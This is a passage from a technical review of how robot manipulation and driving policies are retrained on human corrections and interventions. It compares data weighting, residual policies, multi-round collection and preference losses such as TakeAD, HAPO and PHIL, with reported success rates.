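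Real robots fall at various points between these cases. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) ran a low-cost arm that moved a cube between a table and a tray. It placed the cube successfully in 28 of 47 attempts overall and in 8 of the 13 that came straight after a failed placement. These similar rates are what independence predicts, although 13 retries can't rule out a moderate dependence. Between attempts, the arm was programmed to return to the pose from which every demonstration had started. The placing policy had failed five times out of five when each attempt began wherever the last one had ended, and adding this return was enough to fix that.

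Returning only the arm to its starting pose is often not enough. In *FAR*, Hao, Syed and colleagues (2026) gave policies up to five attempts at each of six simulated tasks. The arm returned to its starting pose between attempts, but the objects stayed where the failed attempt had left them. Average success rose from 47.0% to 59.1%, but would have reached about 95% if the attempts had been independent. On the cube-poking task, four extra attempts raised success only from 36.0% to 37.3%. RaC's operators can do better than a programmed return because they can also put the hanger and the shirt back.

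Another reason for repeated failure is that many policies can't remember the last attempt. RaC's policy receives only the current camera images and the robot's state. After a clean recovery, it chooses from the same distribution of motions as before, so it depends on random sampling and small changes in the scene to do something different. *LEAF* (2026) reports that AI agents controlling robots solved 14 of 57 tasks they had first failed when they started each retry with no record of earlier attempts, compared with 36 when they kept the full history. Hao and colleagues instead briefly retrained the policy after each failure to avoid the actions that seemed responsible. Together with small random variations in the motion, this raised average success to 63.4%, only slightly more than plain retrying.

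*RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared going back with going forward more directly. It placed the VLA π0.5 in 200 simulated situations where a task had gone off course. π0.5 finished the task 64.4% of the time from those states and 74.0% of the time when the simulator first rewound the scene by 30 steps. It succeeded 71.2% of the time when a second controller, trained on other policies' successful recoveries, first took over for 30 steps. Going back did slightly better, but the simulator rewound the scene perfectly without the robot having to move, whereas a real robot has to carry out the retreat itself and may fail.

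Recovery data can also make a policy retreat too readily. Jiang and colleagues found that policies cloned from late corrections often made recovery movements when nothing was wrong. RaC's successful runs in simulation were longer than those of the other methods. Retries explain much of the extra time, but needless retreats may account for some of it.

### Staging the failure in advance

RaC requires someone to watch the policy and wait for it to fail. It is much quicker to stage the failure by hand.

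In *EgoRecovery*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made this faster still by recording people fixing staged failures with their own hands. This method produced about 517 recordings per hour, compared with 49 when operators fixed the failures by controlling the robot. Hand movements don't translate directly into robot commands, so the policy learned only the timing and size of the correction from these recordings. It learned the direction, contact and commands from a smaller set of robot recordings.

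Each policy had 20 runs on each of four table-top tasks, starting from failed states. A policy trained on 50 successful robot demonstrations per task never recovered. Adding 50 robot recoveries raised success to 52.5%, and adding 300 human recoveries as well raised it to 85.0%. With the human recoveries but no robot ones, success was 8.8%.

These are large improvements, but Ge and colleagues staged the test failures too, drawing them from the same families as the training failures. The results therefore show that policies can learn to recover from failures people thought to stage, but not how often those failures occur when the policy runs by itself.

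A staged failure can differ from a real one even if it looks right. When someone lays a hanger on the table for a recording, the hanger probably lies flat within easy reach, with the arm stationary nearby. When the policy drops the hanger, it may be caught in a fold of the shirt while the arm is still moving towards the collar. Even if the person picks the right failures to stage, the policy may fail in new ways after retraining.

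*RoboRecover* suggests that many failures are specific to the policy that produced them. On RoboTwin, a set of simulated two-armed tasks, Li and colleagues restarted four policies from states in which those same policies had failed. The policies recovered only 15% to 20% of the time, while the best of the other policies recovered from the same states 58% to 70% of the time. The gap is partly a selection effect, because a policy's own failures will include situations it handles badly. Still, most of these states were not especially hard in general, so a person who stages failures that look difficult could easily miss them.

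In simulation, a person can correct a policy's real failures without having to watch for them live or guess what they will be. *FailPoint-X* (2026) describes a system that runs a fixed policy without supervision, saves the simulator's state when the policy fails, and later restores that state for a person to take over. Developers can't save and restore a physical scene in this way.

### Adding noise while the expert demonstrates

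Zhang and colleagues added noise to the expert's actions so that the recordings would include small corrections. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) had earlier proposed a version, *DART*, that adjusts the amount of noise during data collection. The training data pairs each observation with the expert's intended action, without the noise, so the policy learns the correction and not the noise.

DART matches the noise to the policy's own errors, because too little noise produces no useful mistakes and too much makes the task impossible to demonstrate. It trains a policy on the demonstrations so far, measures how far the policy's actions differ from the supervisor's, and uses noise of about that size for the next batch. *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (2021) explains this as minimising a bound on the difference between the noisy supervisor's runs and those the policy would produce. If the noise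 has a normal distribution, the best variance is the policy's average squared error.

When human supervisors taught a real robot to grasp objects in clutter, DART performed 62% better on average than behaviour cloning. It also avoids running a bad policy during training. On a simulated humanoid, DART's noise reduced the supervisor's total reward by only 5%, while the policies that DAgger ran earned 80% less than the supervisor.

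However, noise that matches the size of the policy's errors does not reproduce their pattern. Independent noise pushes the hanger left on one step and right on the next, so much of it cancels out, whereas a policy that always aims slightly left drifts further with every step.

### Turning a few corrections into many

IntervenGen combines the policy's own mistakes with a small number of human corrections. Hoque, Mandlekar and colleagues (2024) tested it on robots with inaccurate estimates of an object's position. In one task, the robot had to place a square nut on a peg, but its sensor reading of the peg's position was off by up to 4 cm along each axis.

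Hoque and colleagues turned 10 human interventions, each from a separate run, into 1,000 by adapting them to new situations. The system moves the peg, adds a new sensor error and runs the policy until it detects a mistake by contact. The system then picks one of the human corrections and shifts and rotates it so that the gripper moves relative to the peg's new position as it did relative to the old one. The robot moves in a straight line to the start of this adapted path and follows it. If the task succeeds, the correction joins the training set.

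A policy trained on this data outperformed one trained on 100 human interventions by 24%, and the data took 12% as long to collect. The mistakes are more realistic than staged ones because the policy makes them itself in each new scene. The corrections are less varied because they all derive from the same ten human corrections, but the success check removes those that fail.

The method requires the true positions of the objects while it generates data, and the task has to break down into known steps, each tied to one object. A nut and a peg meet these conditions. A shirt collar folds differently every time, so no single position and rotation would carry a correction from one shirt to the next. The robot also needs some sign that it has made a mistake, such as the feel of a contact or a gripper that has closed on nothing. Otherwise the policy can't learn when to use the correction.

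Other methods generate both the mistake and its correction. *CCIL* (2023) fits a model of how actions change the state to the expert's recordings, then searches for nearby states and actions that would lead back to a recorded state. This needs no extra human input, but the model is only reliable close to the recordings, so, like noise, it mainly supplies small corrections. *Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (2026) goes further from the expert's path. Its system, Dream2Fix, alters the actions in a successful demonstration and uses a generative model to produce a video of the resulting failure. It calculates the correction from the alteration, then uses the failures and corrections to train a vision-language model to diagnose failures and propose fixes. Because the developers chose the alterations, the generated failures may miss the policy's real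 mistakes, just as staged ones can.

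## How is the policy retrained on corrections without losing what it could do?

IntervenGen could turn ten corrections into a thousand because it had the true position of every object. Most developers have only the corrections people gave, perhaps a few minutes of them alongside many hours of demonstrations. If developers add the corrections to the old data, they may be too rare to change the policy. If developers train on the corrections alone, the policy may lose skills it already had, because corrections come from unusual states and show little of the ordinary task.

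### Balancing old and new data

Suppose the shirt-hanging robot has 1,000 minutes of demonstrations and 10 minutes of corrections, all of which show the arm picking up a dropped hanger. The developer can weight the usual imitation loss by the source of each recorded frame:

L(π) = −(1/N) Σ w(c_i) · log π(a_i | o_i), with w(c) = P*(c)/P(c).

Here c_i is the source of frame i, P(c) is that source's share of the data, and P*(c) is the share the developer wants it to have in training. Sampling sources in the proportions P* has the same effect on average as applying the weights.

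Without weighting, corrections make up 10/1,010 of the data, or about 1%, so a training batch of 128 frames contains 1.3 correction frames on average. If the developer gives each source half of the batch, it contains 64. Each correction frame then has a weight of 50.5 and each demonstration frame a weight of 0.505, so one correction frame counts as much as 100 demonstration frames.

The weights matter most where the old and new data disagree. Suppose the arm sometimes blocks the camera's view of the gripper, so that 20 seconds of demonstrations and 2 seconds of corrections contain nearly identical images. In the demonstrations the arm carries on to the collar, and in the corrections it goes down to the table. Without weighting, the best-fitting policy sends the arm to the table 9% of the time (2/22). With balanced sampling, it does so 91% of the time (200/220). The unweighted policy usually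 ignores a dropped hanger, while the balanced one often reaches for the table with a hanger still in the gripper. No choice of weights fixes both errors, but a second camera might.

Balanced sampling also repeats the corrections many times. If training draws ten times as many frames as the dataset contains, uniform sampling uses each frame about 10 times. Balanced sampling uses each demonstration frame about 5 times and each correction frame about 505 times, so the policy may memorise the particular hangers and tables it saw. Drawing a smaller share of samples from the corrections reduces this risk. *VLX-Go* (2026), which trains a robot to follow people, draws 20% of its training samples from the policy's own runs, labelled by a program, and 80% from demonstrations. In the shirt example, that split would use each correction frame 25 times as often as each demonstration frame.

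### How much a policy can forget

Karli and Fitzgerald (2026), in *RECALL*, measured how retraining on corrections affects tasks that received none. They started with π0-FAST, a VLA that succeeded 59.8% of the time on ten simulated tasks. For its five worst tasks, they recorded an expert finishing the task from the first state where a separate model predicted that the robot needed help. They then retrained the policy in several ways and tested it on all ten tasks.

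| Training | Success on the five corrected tasks | Success on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| New recordings only | 0.4% | 56.4% |
| New recordings only, very low learning rate | 34.4% | 91.2% |
| New recordings only, with a penalty on changing important parameters | 32.0% | 90.8% |
| New recordings mixed with all the old data | 49.2% | 95.6% |

Training on the new recordings alone damaged performance on the other tasks and almost eliminated success on the tasks the recordings covered. A likely reason is that the recordings began partway through each task, so the policy lost the opening moves needed to reach that point. These results are for the best version saved during training, and success on the uncorrected tasks fell further as training continued.

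The penalty in the third row is elastic weight consolidation, which adds λ Σ F_j (θ_j − θ_0,j)² to the loss. θ_0,j is the old value of parameter j, and F_j estimates how much the old behaviour depends on it. Like the low learning rate, the penalty preserved old skills largely by limiting how much the policy changed, which also limited what it learned. Mixing the corrections with the old data did better on both groups of tasks and raised overall success to 72.4%. Using the same number of ordinary demonstrations instead of corrections, also mixed with the old data, raised it only to 60.2%.

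Losses can be even larger when the new data covers entirely new tasks. *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) reports a policy that reached 93% on its new tasks while its success on ten earlier ones fell from 90.8% to 16.6%, with six of them at 0%. Testing only the new tasks would have missed this loss. When the old data is unavailable, developers can record the policy performing the earlier tasks and replay those recordings during retraining. In a second setup, this raised success on the earlier tasks from 21.4% to 36.0%, which is still poor.

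### Giving interventions more weight

*Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020) introduced Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), an early form of balanced sampling for robot arms. Half of each training batch comes from human interventions and half from everything else, including the frames where the policy was in control. HG-DAgger discards those frames. Mandlekar and colleagues argue that discarding them can change the policy's behaviour so much that it starts making new kinds of mistakes.

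Mandlekar and colleagues tested IWR on a simulated arm that had to pick up a rod and thread it through a ring. After three rounds of interventions, IWR succeeded 87.3% of the time, compared with 75.3% for HG-DAgger and 74.7% for a version of IWR without balancing. The difference came mostly from how the methods used the data, since IWR also reached 87.3% when trained on the recordings collected for HG-DAgger.

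*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) describes Sirius, a system that also uses the timing of each takeover. A takeover suggests that the robot had just done something wrong, so Sirius gives zero weight to the 15 robot actions before it, which span about two seconds. Interventions make up half of the training samples, demonstrations keep the share they have in the dataset, and the robot's other actions fill the remainder. Success was highest when interventions made up half of the samples, and removing the special weighting of any one type of data made the policy worse.

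These rules suit a robot that has worked for a long time and recorded mostly its own actions. They don't directly fit the shirt example, where demonstrations naturally make up 99% of the data, so interventions can't make up 50%. A later implementation caps demonstrations at 50%, which turns the rule into ordinary balanced sampling.

*Learning to Fold* (2026), which describes a prizewinning entry in a garment-folding competition, uses a more gradual weighting scheme. Corrections have the highest weight and robot actions far from any takeover have a lower one. The weight on robot actions falls to zero over the five seconds before a takeover.

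Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues also tested whether a robot needs to keep all its old data. They limited storage to 500 runs, between 15% and 30% of the total, deleting the runs with the fewest interventions first. The resulting policies matched or beat those trained on everything and learned twice as fast. But each policy performed a single task, so this result doesn't justify deleting recordings of other tasks that a robot still has to perform.

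### Nudging the robot while its policy runs

Weighting still changes the whole network. A developer can instead freeze the original policy and train a small residual policy that adjusts its output. If the original policy outputs a_base and the residual policy outputs Δa, the robot carries out a_base + Δa, so its behaviour is unchanged wherever Δa is zero.

*Compliant Residual DAgger* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) collects corrections for such a policy by letting a person push the arm, using a handle mounted on its end, while the base policy keeps running. The arm gives way like a spring with a stiffness of about 1,000 newtons per metre, so a steady push of 10 newtons moves it about a centimetre from its planned path. The person can feel where the policy is heading, and a larger correction takes more force. A button on the handle marks the start and end of each correction, and a sensor records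 the forces. In an ordinary takeover, control switches abruptly, which can jolt an arm that is pressing against something.

Once a second, the base policy outputs 32 positions spaced 0.1 seconds apart. The residual policy runs 50 times a second. It receives camera images, the arm's position and recent force readings, and outputs small changes to the next five positions, spaced 0.02 seconds apart. It also outputs a target contact force and torque, which a controller uses to adjust how hard the arm pushes. The residual policy can therefore add force sensing and control to a base policy trained only on positions, using a small number of corrections.

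The residual policy also has to learn when to make no correction. On one of the two test tasks, Xu and colleagues included the uncorrected frames with a target of zero. On the other, they recorded 15 of the 50 correction episodes with the person holding the handle throughout, even when little or no correction was necessary. They sampled the moments just after a correction began four times as often as others. The policy got worse when they increased sampling of the moments just before a correction, which supports the zero weight that Sirius gives them.

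Each base policy was trained on 150 demonstrations, and each update used 50 correction episodes. The first task was to slide two fingers under a book lying on a shelf, tip it up and push it against the shelf wall so it stood by itself. The residual policy raised success on this task from 40% to 100%, measured over 20 trials. On the second task, fitting a thin belt around two pulleys, success rose from 20% to 70%.

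The usual ways of updating the policy did much worse. Averaged over three ways of collecting corrections, retraining from scratch on all the data lowered success by 1.7 percentage points on the book task and raised it by 5 on the belt task. Fine-tuning on the corrections alone lowered success by 30 points on the book task and 15 on the belt task. The retrained policies moved steadily but learned little from the corrections, while the fine-tuned ones made noisy movements that soon took them into unfamiliar states.

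This doesn't show that a residual policy is always better, because the successful version had force readings, which the retrained and fine-tuned policies did not. Without them, the residual policy completed the book task 35% of the time, slightly less often than the base policy. With force readings but ordinary takeover data, it did worse than with nudges, by 45 points on the book task and 30 points on the belt task. Xu and colleagues also reported no comparison with balanced retraining, which might have stopped the old data from outweighing the corrections.

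Giving the residual policy the base policy's proposed action as an input raised its success rate from 75% to 100% with books but lowered it from 70% to 25% with belts. The main results use the better version for each task, so someone applying the method to a new task may have to try both.

Xu and colleagues recommend starting with a base policy that already succeeds at least 10% to 20% of the time. A person could guide a tilted hanger into a collar with a nudge, but retrieving a hanger from the table would be much harder because they would have to push against a base policy that was still moving the arm towards the shirt.

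### Restricting the change to near-misses

A residual policy can still interfere in situations where nothing is wrong. *FlowCorrect* (Welte, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adds a gate that switches the correction on only in situations like those a person has corrected. The method is meant for near-misses, in which the robot almost reaches the right position and a small nudge would be enough. The person supplies the nudge by holding a button and moving a virtual-reality controller, and the system adds that movement to the policy's action.

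The base policy uses flow matching, in which each step from noise to motion adds a predicted velocity. FlowCorrect freezes this policy and adds about 10,000 trainable parameters that change the velocity. At step n, the training target is

v* = (a_corr − x_n) / (remaining time),

where x_n is the partly formed motion and a_corr is the corrected action. Following this velocity to the end would produce the corrected action. The gate is a second small network that uses the current observation to predict whether the next few actions need correcting.

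Welte and colleagues tested four table-top tasks, with a base policy trained on only eight demonstrations for each. They picked four starting conditions per task in which the policy did badly, and recorded ten corrected runs for each. They also added five successful, uncorrected runs per task. In the difficult conditions, successes rose from 4 to 134 out of 160 trials. Retraining the whole network on the same runs did slightly better, with 147 successes.

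They also tested each policy from 30 ordinary starting positions, to check whether the corrections had damaged its normal behaviour.

| Policy | Success from ordinary positions |
|---|---|
| Base policy | 49.8% |
| FlowCorrect | 65.0% |
| FlowCorrect without the gate | 54.2% |
| Whole network retrained | 57.5% |
| Whole network retrained without the five successful runs | 36.7% |

Retraining improved ordinary performance with just five successful runs per task, but damaged it without them. The gate also helped. However, these results are averages, which can rise even if the policy starts failing from some positions it used to handle.

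The restriction to small, local changes also has a drawback. When a pouring task used a shorter cup, FlowCorrect succeeded in 2 of 10 trials, while the retrained network succeeded in all 10. In another task, two neighbouring positions needed corrections in different directions. FlowCorrect applied the same correction too widely and succeeded in only 3 of 10 trials from one of the positions.

### One large batch or several rounds

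A developer with time for 100 correction episodes could collect them all while running the original policy, or retrain partway through and correct the new policy's mistakes. *I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026) compared one batch of 100 with four rounds of 25 on two simulated tasks. A person decided when to intervene, and a program with access to the simulator's state carried out the correction. After every round, the researchers retrained the policy from the same initial weights on all the data so far.

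They also compared four ways of using the data. The base policies succeeded 39.6% of the time at opening a fridge and picking up a radio, and 53.2% of the time at putting strawberries in a bowl.

| Training method | Fridge and radio: one batch | Fridge and radio: four rounds | Strawberries: one batch | Strawberries: four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations and interventions only, as in HG-DAgger | 80.0% | 90.0% | 89.2% | 92.8% |
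| Sirius weighting | 73.2% | 71.6% | 76.0% | 78.8% |
| All frames, sampled uniformly | 79.2% | 88.0% | 14.8% | 10.8% |
| Residual policy on a frozen base | 21.6% | 19.6% | 45.2% | 46.8% |

With HG-DAgger's choice of data, four rounds did better on both tasks. The 3.6-point difference on strawberries could easily be chance, since each figure comes from 250 trials of a single trained policy. The 10-point difference on the other task is more convincing. Mandlekar and colleagues had found a similar pattern with IWR, where one large round did about as well as three on the threading task but about 7 points worse on a longer coffee-machine task. Multiple rounds may help more in longer tasks, where the first policy rarely reaches the later stages.

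Xu and colleagues found the opposite for their residual policy. Training on one batch of 50 episodes gave 100% success at flipping books, while a policy updated after 20 episodes and then after every 10 more ended up failing every time. The people correcting it had to push harder and harder as the rounds went on. Continued training on changing data may have caused this, but it can't be the whole explanation for residual policies, because Ai and colleagues retrained theirs from scratch in every round and it still gained almost nothing from the extra rounds.

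The two studies seem to disagree more seriously about whether residual policies work at all, but their results are compatible. In the I3L experiment, the residual policy performed worse than the base policy on both tasks. However, it learned from full takeovers, had no force readings and updated its correction only when the base policy made a new plan. Xu and colleagues had already found that takeover data and missing force readings each made their residual policy much worse. Together, the results suggest that residual policies suit small, quick adjustments during contact better than large changes of course.

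Ai and colleagues ran four rounds of retraining on corrections for each of their eight tasks, six on real robots, and selected the data as HG-DAgger does. Average success rose from 25.6% to 93.9%. Adding the same number of demonstrations instead raised it to 58.3%.

### Whole runs or only the interventions

When a person helps a robot finish a task, most of the recording may still show the policy's own actions. In *Pixel-UMI*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested whether to keep those actions in the training data. Their mobile robot had two tasks, folding a cardboard box and hanging up a jacket. They collected 60 successful corrected runs per task in each of two rounds and sampled all the training data uniformly. They measured average task progress, which gives credit for partial completion.

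Keeping whole runs raised progress from 6.8% to 50.7% after one round and 79.8% after two, while keeping only the interventions raised it to 47.3% and 69.8%. RaC excludes the robot's actions in any run that needed a takeover from the training data.

The I3L results suggest that training on the robot's own actions can hurt the policy. On the fridge task, using every frame did almost as well as using only demonstrations and interventions, but on the strawberry task it did very badly. Ai and colleagues think the policy learned from its own poor actions. Sirius tries to avoid this by removing only the robot's actions just before a takeover, but in the I3L experiments it did worse than removing all the robot's actions.

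The disagreement may come from how the demonstrations were collected. In Pixel-UMI, people recorded the original demonstrations without the robot, using handheld grippers and a head-mounted camera. Those recordings lack the robot's actual commands and some of its camera views, so even routine stretches of a robot run contain new information. In I3L, the demonstrations came from the robot, so the policy's own actions added less information, and training on them could still teach it mistakes.

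Another result from Liu, Tao and colleagues fits this explanation. A policy trained only on the complete robot runs, without the original human demonstrations, reached 73.4%, slightly more than the 69.8% for human demonstrations plus interventions. However, 20 trials per task are too few to establish such a small difference.

Both studies trained a separate policy for each task in these comparisons, so neither can show whether correcting a policy on one task makes it worse at another. A developer who corrects one task in a multi-task policy still has to retest the other tasks after each update.

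## Does it help to treat an intervention as a preference or a reward?

When Sirius retrains a robot, it gives zero weight to the robot's actions in the two seconds before each takeover. This stops the policy from imitating its own mistakes, but it also discards the evidence that those actions were mistakes. If an operator takes over while the arm is carrying an empty gripper towards the collar, the operator supplies a good action, and the timing shows that the robot was doing something wrong. Several methods use both pieces of information to train the policy towards the operator's action and away from its own, either by comparing the two directly or by turning the takeover into a reward.

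### What the timing of a takeover reveals

*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) introduced an early method of this kind, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL). It assumes that a person leaves the robot alone while its behaviour is good enough, even if they would have acted differently. EIL therefore treats robot actions well before a takeover as good enough and those just before it as bad. The robot also learns to imitate the person's own actions.

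The policy learns a cost Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and always picks the action with the lowest cost. Training pushes the costs towards three conditions, where B is a fixed threshold:

- Q(s, a) ≤ B if the robot's action was good enough.
- Q(s, a) > B if the robot's action was bad.
- Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) if the person chose a, for every alternative a′.

Without the first two conditions, EIL reduces to HG-DAgger. Spencer and colleagues show that a policy trained only on the third condition can become nearly optimal at recovering while remaining arbitrarily bad at avoiding situations that require recovery.

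They tested this on a one-tenth-scale car that chose among 64 short manoeuvres and had to take a sharp right turn. HG-DAgger stopped hitting things after 560 time steps, 223 of them under human control, while EIL needed 1,120 steps, 311 of them under human control. But HG-DAgger's car weaved, and its final policy scored 0.0217 on a measure of jerky steering, compared with 0.0135 for EIL and 0.0114 for the human driver. Spencer and colleagues blame the weaving on training data that consisted largely of sharp recoveries. The weaving resembles the unnecessary recovery movements that Jiang and colleagues later counted, but the evidence is weak because the test involved only one driver and one corner.

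Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, studied the timing of interventions, using 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm. One model learned from the moments before each takeover, on the assumption that the person's opinion of the robot fell steadily until they stepped in. Another learned by comparing the person's correction with the motion the robot had planned. The first was better at predicting when a person would intervene, and the second was slightly better at inferring where the person wanted the arm to go. The two signals therefore carry different information, but Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used either to train a policy.

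Deciding which robot actions caused the takeover is harder. EIL marks the last 15 steps before a takeover as bad, whatever happened in them. If a hanger falls because of a poor grip five seconds earlier, a short window like this marks the reach for the collar as bad and the grip as good enough.

### Takeovers as rewards

Reinforcement learning can penalise actions further back in time, because it evaluates an action by what happens later. In *RLIF* (2023), the robot receives a penalty whenever the person decides to intervene, so it learns to act in ways that lead to fewer interventions. The method needs no separate measure of success. It also doesn't require an especially good operator, which is useful because people's corrections are often mediocre, as the *Q-OIL* study found.

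A penalty indicates only that something was wrong. To find a better action, the algorithm has to try others or use the person's actions, which are also added to its training data. The reward also depends on the person intervening consistently. If an operator never steps in when the shirt robot stands still, the robot can avoid penalties by standing still.

HIL-SERL, the system in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), instead rewards the robot for completing the task. According to *ReF-HIL* (2026), HIL-SERL stores demonstrations and live interventions with the robot's own experience and learns from all of them. The interventions help with exploration, since a robot that never finds the socket by itself gets no reward for inserting a plug. Once a person has guided it to the socket, the algorithm can learn which actions led to the reward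 and then look for faster ones.

Other methods combine rewards and preferences. *OHP-RL* (2026) uses the preference implied by each intervention to guide policy updates directly, alongside the task reward. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) extends the preference to states the robot was predicted to reach next.

These methods have mostly trained fairly small policies. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* that reinforcement learning becomes unstable with large VLAs and that value functions are hard to generalise. This is one reason to use a preference loss, which needs neither a value function nor trial-and-error updates.

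### TakeAD: preferring the expert's action

*TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applied a preference loss to takeovers in simulated driving. PDM-Lite, a rule-based program, stood in for the human driver. It could read the simulator's record of roads, vehicles and signs directly, while the policy had only camera images and a navigation command. PDM-Lite took over for two seconds when it predicted a collision or its steering differed too much from the policy's.

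Each round began by collecting about 5,800 to 8,600 samples from takeovers of the current policy. The policy then imitated a mixture of the original demonstrations and all the takeovers so far, as in DAgger. Finally, it trained on preferences from the latest takeovers, with the expert's action preferred and the policy's own most probable action rejected. The loss was a variant of DPO called SimPO, which needs no reference policy. Apart from a constant, it is

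−log σ(β · [log π(a_expert | o) − log π(a_policy | o)] − γ),

where β and γ were both 0.1.

This preference loss can add new behaviour because the policy never has to produce the preferred action itself. Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian and the policy gives braking a probability of 0.0001. Ranking the policy's own runs would teach it nothing about braking until it happened to brake in one of them. Here the expert brakes, and the loss pushes up the score for braking with strength β · σ(−z), where z is the expression inside σ in the loss. That strength is 0.074 in this case, about 40% more than the 0.053 it would be if the policy gave braking and not braking equal probability.

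On 220 test routes, adding the two stages separately and together gave these results:

| Training after the initial imitation | Success rate | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.35% | 61.82 |
| DAgger only | 29.82% | 63.64 |
| Preference loss only | 33.18% | 63.44 |
| DAgger, then preference loss | 34.88% | 65.85 |

Liu, Gao and colleagues explain that imitation makes good actions more likely but doesn't suppress bad ones, while preference training alone struggles because the initial policy can't yet handle the situations that lead to takeovers. On this view, DAgger serves as a warm-up for preference training.

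The success rates support the first half of this explanation better than the second. The preference loss alone produced 7.83 of the 9.53 points gained by the full method and beat DAgger alone, whereas it should have done badly if the policy needed a warm-up before it could learn from preferences. Running DAgger first added another 1.70 points, or about four routes. The driving score, which also reflects partial completion and traffic violations, supports the need for a warm-up more strongly. On that measure, DAgger and the preference loss did about equally well alone, and combining them gained more than the sum of their separate gains.

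The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. The DAgger stage made one pass through the takeovers and the original demonstrations together, while the preference stage made ten passes through the takeovers alone, at a lower learning rate. The original demonstrations may have diluted the takeovers, as with the shirt robot's ten minutes of corrections. Imitating the takeovers alone for ten passes would show how much of the advantage comes from rejecting the policy's action.

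Further rounds raised the success rate to 40.83% by the fourth, after which it stopped improving. Success in emergency-braking scenarios rose from 36.67% to 56.67%, and in overtaking from 13.33% to 35.56%. The policy still performed far worse than its teacher, PDM-Lite, which completed 83.49% of routes. Liu, Gao and colleagues attribute the plateau to the base model, which detects traffic lights as objects but doesn't recognise whether they are red or green. More labels therefore can't teach the policy to respond to a light's colour.

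The car also tended to remain stationary after stopping, so they added a hand-written rule that presses the throttle if it stands still for 2.5 seconds with no vehicle ahead. The choice of takeover triggers may have contributed, because neither responds directly to a car that fails to move off. The takeovers therefore probably contained few examples of an expert correcting this behaviour.

### HAPO: marking the last ten steps as undesirable

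DPO compares two actions in the same situation. A rule-based expert running alongside the policy can easily provide such pairs, but on a real robot, an operator usually takes over after the bad action has changed the scene. The operator can't put the hanger back in the gripper exactly as it was to record a better action from the same situation.

Xia and colleagues avoid the need for pairs in a method called HAPO. They mark the ten robot actions before each takeover as undesirable and treat the other actions as desirable, including the person's corrections. At the 20 actions per second they used on their real robot, ten actions last half a second. They then adapt Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation (KTO), a method that learns from individual examples labelled good or bad. For an action a, let

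r = log(π(a | o)/π_ref(a | o)),

which is positive if the new policy is more likely than the reference policy to take that action. Training increases λ_D · σ(r − z₀) for desirable actions and λ_U · σ(z₀ − r) for undesirable ones. The term z₀ measures how far the policy as a whole has moved from the reference.

The weights λ_D and λ_U depend on how far the policy's action is from the recorded one. A good action gets more weight if the policy is far from it, and a bad action gets more weight if the policy is close to it. Xia and colleagues introduced these weights because the VLA they trained encodes movements as discrete tokens, and a token's probability doesn't show how far the resulting movement is from the right one.

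They started with OpenVLA, trained on 300 demonstrations, and collected 50 runs with interventions for each of four simulated tasks. In a second test, they changed an object's position, the background or an object's texture, collected 20 runs under each change and retrained with 20 of the original demonstrations. They then checked performance on the unchanged tasks.

| Method | Four original tasks | Three changed tasks | Unchanged versions after the second test |
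|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 40.5% | 21.3% | 39.3% |
| DAgger | 39.0% | 22.7% | 30.7% |
| Sirius | 39.5% | 18.7% | 28.0% |
| DPO | 37.0% | 14.0% | 33.3% |
| KTO | 43.5% | 24.0% | 39.3% |
| HAPO | 48.0% | 28.0% | 45.3% |

HAPO came first in all three columns. Its result in the last column may be its best, since both imitation methods made the policy lose some of what it could already do. DPO did worst on the original and changed tasks, probably because its rejected actions weren't real mistakes. Xia and colleagues created them by adding random noise to the policy's own actions.

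When a real robot had to fit a square piece onto a peg, HAPO raised its success rate from 65% to 85% in normal conditions and from 25% to 55% when the peg moved. The DAgger version scored 65% in normal conditions and 10% when the peg moved. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

Cloning did surprisingly poorly in Xia and colleagues' HAPO study, where it didn't help at all, although cloning corrections worked very well for Ai and colleagues. The tasks and policies differed, and so did the training data. The HAPO study's version of DAgger imitated the demonstrations together with the interaction runs, which contain both robot and human actions. It may therefore have learned to repeat some of the mistakes that HAPO was learning to avoid. Cloning only the demonstrations and corrections, which worked best in the I3L experiments, would have been a stronger baseline.

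### The same corrections with two losses

Jiang and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison with PHIL, the system that previews the robot's motion through a headset. PHIL keeps querying the policy during a takeover without carrying out its proposals, so it obtains real pairs from the same physical state. If ℓ(A) is the policy's ordinary imitation loss for a motion A, the preference loss is

−log σ(β · [ℓ(A_rejected) − ℓ(A_corrected)]).

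The policy lowers this loss by reproducing the corrected motion more accurately than the rejected one. It also keeps imitating the original demonstrations.

Jiang and colleagues trained a diffusion policy on five correction episodes per task, using either cloning or this loss. Averaging their results over the four tasks gives the following success rates, with 100 trials behind each figure:

| Corrections | Cloning | Preference loss |
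|---|---|---|
| Late, after or near an error | 37% | 31% |
| Early, before a predicted error | 40% | 54% |
| Two early and three late episodes | 52% | 12% |

With early corrections, the preference loss was clearly better than cloning overall, mainly because of two tasks. Success rose from 40% to 68% on folding a towel and from 28% to 52% on cooking a carrot. It rose only from 36% to 40% on putting a lemon in a drawer and stayed at 56% on picking up a banana. With late corrections, the preference loss did no better than cloning on any task.

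The two losses have almost the same best result, 52% for cloning and 54% for preferences. The preference loss makes better use of early corrections, but a developer who can also collect late ones may do just as well with cloning. The preference loss's collapse to 12% on mixed data is a practical risk, since ordinary operators will intervene sometimes early and sometimes late. Jiang and colleagues don't explain the collapse, but it may happen because early and late corrections call for conflicting motions in similar-looking situations, such as moving straight towards the carrot or backing away first. Cloning can represent both motions, while a loss that makes one less likely may damage the other.

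### Teaching a new style of folding

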